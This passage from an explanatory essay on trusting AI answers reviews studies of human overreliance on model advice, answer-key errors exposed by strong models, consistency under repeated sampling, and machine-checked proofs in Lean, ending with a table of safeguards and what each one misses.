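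Other participants saw explanations that differed in length and in how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, but no better at telling which were right. Their AUROC at telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with replies that gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

People responded sensibly to expressions of doubt. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's token confidence, people's estimates of whether the model was right became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But the answers people then chose for themselves were no more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people were right 33% of the time when they overruled the model, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of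 the time. Most participants lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one, so expressions of doubt are most useful to people who have another way to find the answer.

These models are old, and the researchers chose questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People's trust would look less excessive on a more typical mix of questions.

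AI advice can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions so that the advice would be wrong, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time. In most of the experiments, participants who asked for advice saw one of three recorded wrong answers.

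In an experiment with 310 people, the share of "I don't know" responses (including blanks) fell from 44% without AI to 3% with it. The accuracy figures come from three later experiments. When no money was at stake, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. They answered more questions with AI but got fewer right, so the advice must have led people away from some correct answers.

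One of these experiments also measured people's confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI, average confidence was 29.6 and accuracy was 28%. With AI, confidence was 75.9 and accuracy was 10%. If the scale is read as a percentage, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 2 points to about 66.

Small payments helped a little. In one experiment, participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with a reminder before every question. Among those with access to AI, this raised accuracy from 11% to 16% and "I don't know" responses from 2% to 8%. Without AI, people facing the same payments said "I don't know" 41% of the time. Advice that appeared automatically had about the same effect as advice people had to request.

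The study shows that people may not notice when a system is outside its area of competence. It doesn't show that AI advice generally makes people less accurate, because following an adviser who is usually right is sensible. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the six questions to GPT-5.5 and two other strong models, all three were often right on five but failed on the hardest. A user who had learned to trust them on those five would have had little reason to doubt their answers to the sixth.

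Telling users how accurate a system is overall may not solve this. In *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), 272 participants saw an AI system's performance described in one of five ways. Stating its overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but describing its performance on similar past cases did, especially when the system was confident but wrong. The participants made better decisions without reporting that they understood the system any better.

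A system's accuracy on similar cases is more informative than its overall accuracy. Suppose a system is right on 95% of 900 common cases and 45% of 100 unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is 90%, which gives a user no reason to treat any case differently. A user who knew the accuracy for each group would accept most of the answers on common cases and check those on unusual ones. Measuring accuracy on similar cases requires a record of past cases with known outcomes and a sound way of deciding which cases are similar.

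### When experts and a system disagree

People usually judge a system's answers against those of experts. This becomes less reliable when the system is as good as the experts, as Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues found in *TheoPhysEval* (2026). They collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. Most would take a leading expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run programs, solved 49.

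The researchers had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. In every case, Astra's answer matched the corrected solution.

Errors in a test's answer key can make a system look overconfident, as they did in *Humanity's Last Exam*. For example, a system might give 50 answers, each at 98% confidence, and get 49 right. If the answer key is wrong on five of those 49, the system scores 88% and appears to be 10 points overconfident. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that expert re-grading exposed faulty evaluations in other physics tests.

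Correcting a reference solution only after a strong model disagrees with it introduces its own bias. If the model and the expert make the same mistake, nobody rechecks the solution, so these corrections can raise the model's score but can't lower it.

Astra also made errors. Without web search, it solved 46 problems but wrongly rejected two of the others as impossible. When an expert and a strong system disagree, there is reason to redo the calculation by another method, because neither the expert's reputation nor the system's confidence is enough to show who is right.

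Chandra and colleagues ran each system only once in each condition and didn't measure confidence. Their problems were also fully specified, with answers that a program could check. Much of physics is choosing which question to ask and turning it into a calculation, and they think current systems are weaker at this, judging from experience rather than measurement. A system's record on well-defined calculations is a poor guide to how much to trust it to choose which calculations to do.

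### Right once or right every time

Strong systems still make mistakes on tasks that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts came in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. On average, they would be right on all 16 tries at a family, four for each prompt, 86% of the time.

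Some drop is inevitable. If every try had an independent 97% chance of success, all 16 would succeed only 61% of the time. The models did better than that because their errors were concentrated on particular prompts. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six tries, and the rest came from prompts that it sometimes got right.

Almost all the errors made by the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, were persistent, meaning it got the question wrong on all four tries. Its accuracy was 97.8% on a single try, and its chance of being right at least once in four tries was 97.9%. For the weakest of the 18 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, those figures were 68.7% and 83.6%, so asking again helped it much more than it helped Astra.

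Small changes to a prompt made more difference than repeating it. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the four-prompt families with any error had errors on only one prompt. Rewording a question may therefore expose an error that repeating it would not. But the variants in the test often had different answers from the original, so the test doesn't directly measure how well rewording works as a check.

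Asking a different company's model is a less independent check than it seems, because models tend to fail on the same prompts. In one family of four spatial prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same one, while the other three caused few errors. Across all families where at least three models made errors, an average of 61% of the failed tries were on a single prompt. The figure would have been 43% if each model's errors had fallen on a random prompt in the family.

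Kelly and colleagues recorded whether models hedged when they failed, but didn't measure confidence. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the prompts they failed, Google's on 14% and OpenAI's on 7%. The researchers didn't examine hedging in right answers, so these figures don't show whose hedges better predict a wrong answer. The study's error rates also differ from those in everyday use, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one model had failed during development.

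### What a machine-checked proof adds

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on a construction that the error affected.

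Three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) were withdrawn within a day, but this is not the error rate. OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to an updated citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more errors. The case also shows how one mistake can spread when later work builds on it. The 1,000-answer example ignores this because it treats every answer as separate.

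A proof assistant removes much of the need to judge a mathematical proof by how confident it sounds. Lean, the most widely used one, checks proofs that people or AI systems have written as computer code. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes it as a response to a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally check every result. Lean accepts a step only if it follows from the definitions and earlier steps. It would reject a proof that went from −x ≤ 3 to x ≤ −3 instead of x ≥ −3, however fluent the accompanying explanation.

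A complete check of this kind would have caught a sign error in the steps of an argument, but it would not show that the theorem is the one people wanted. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a person still has to read the formal statement and compare it with the original conjecture. Goldbach's conjecture, for instance, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone mistakenly wrote that every even number is *at most* the sum of two primes, Lean would accept a proof, because that statement is true and easy to prove.

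Lean also lets an author write "sorry" in place of a proof, and then accepts anything built on that gap. noze found no such gaps in the main files of the ten results it examined. Such a gap is much easier to find than a hidden error in ordinary prose, because a reader can search for "sorry".

Most questions people ask an AI system don't have answers that can be formally proved. Tests can help check code instead, but they cover only the cases someone thought to include. For a medical or legal question, the closest substitute for a proof is a reliable document that supports the answer.

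### What each safeguard misses

| Safeguard | What it needs | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Checking answers | A competent person, a trusted source or a proof checker | Errors that the checker shares or overlooks, or a formal statement of the wrong question |
| Testing calibration on the user's own task | Past questions with reliable answers | Which individual answer is wrong, or problems on new kinds of question |
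| Sampling repeatedly | Several answers to each question | Errors that the system repeats |
| Deferring below a threshold | Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones, and someone better to take over | Errors above the threshold |

Of these, only checking can catch an error regardless of how confident or consistent the system is, but how well it works depends on the checker. In *Humanity's First Exam*, people working without calculators or other tools got 90.8% of the original prompts right, which is below the best models' accuracy across all the prompts. But before the final selection of prompts, people did best on images and worst on mathematical and rule-based tasks, while models did the opposite. A human check is therefore likely to add more when a system describes a photograph than when it sorts a list, since a short program can verify the sorting.

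Testing a system on one's own questions shows what its confidence means for that kind of work. This matters even for a system trained to report its confidence, because such training carries over imperfectly to unfamiliar subjects. The test can take many questions. If a system makes no errors on n test questions, a user can be 95% sure that its error rate is below r only if

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)}$$

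Showing that a system's error rate is below 1% takes 299 test questions answered without a single error, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. For the $50,000 error, where answers must be right 99.99% of the time, it would take about 30,000. These results apply to later questions only if they resemble the test questions. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* makes the same assumption for its certified thresholds. An accurate system also gives the user few errors to learn from. The newer system would make only about 20 errors in 200 answers, too few to show reliably how its confidence differs when it is wrong.

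Repeated sampling needs no answer key, so it is often the easiest safeguard to add. It works best on errors that vary from one try to the next, which seem to be a smaller share of the errors in the strongest model Kelly and colleagues tested. A system that fails every time may still give different wrong answers, and that disagreement would be a warning. The study's figures count failures but don't show whether the wrong answers were the same.

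Deferring answers below a confidence threshold saves the most effort when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In the 1,000-answer example, the newer system's confidence barely does this. Whoever takes over must also be better than the system at the deferred questions. Of the newer system's 55 less confident answers, 45 are right. If a person ignores those answers and gets 70% of the questions right, deferral replaces 10 errors with about 16. That person would help more by checking the system's answers for flaws than by starting again, provided they can recognise a right answer.

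Deferral also leaves the highly confident answers unchecked, so a user who relies on it never learns how many are wrong. Checking a random 100 of the newer system's highly confident answers would turn up about 10 of the 90 errors and show the user that these answers are right about 90% of the time on this task.
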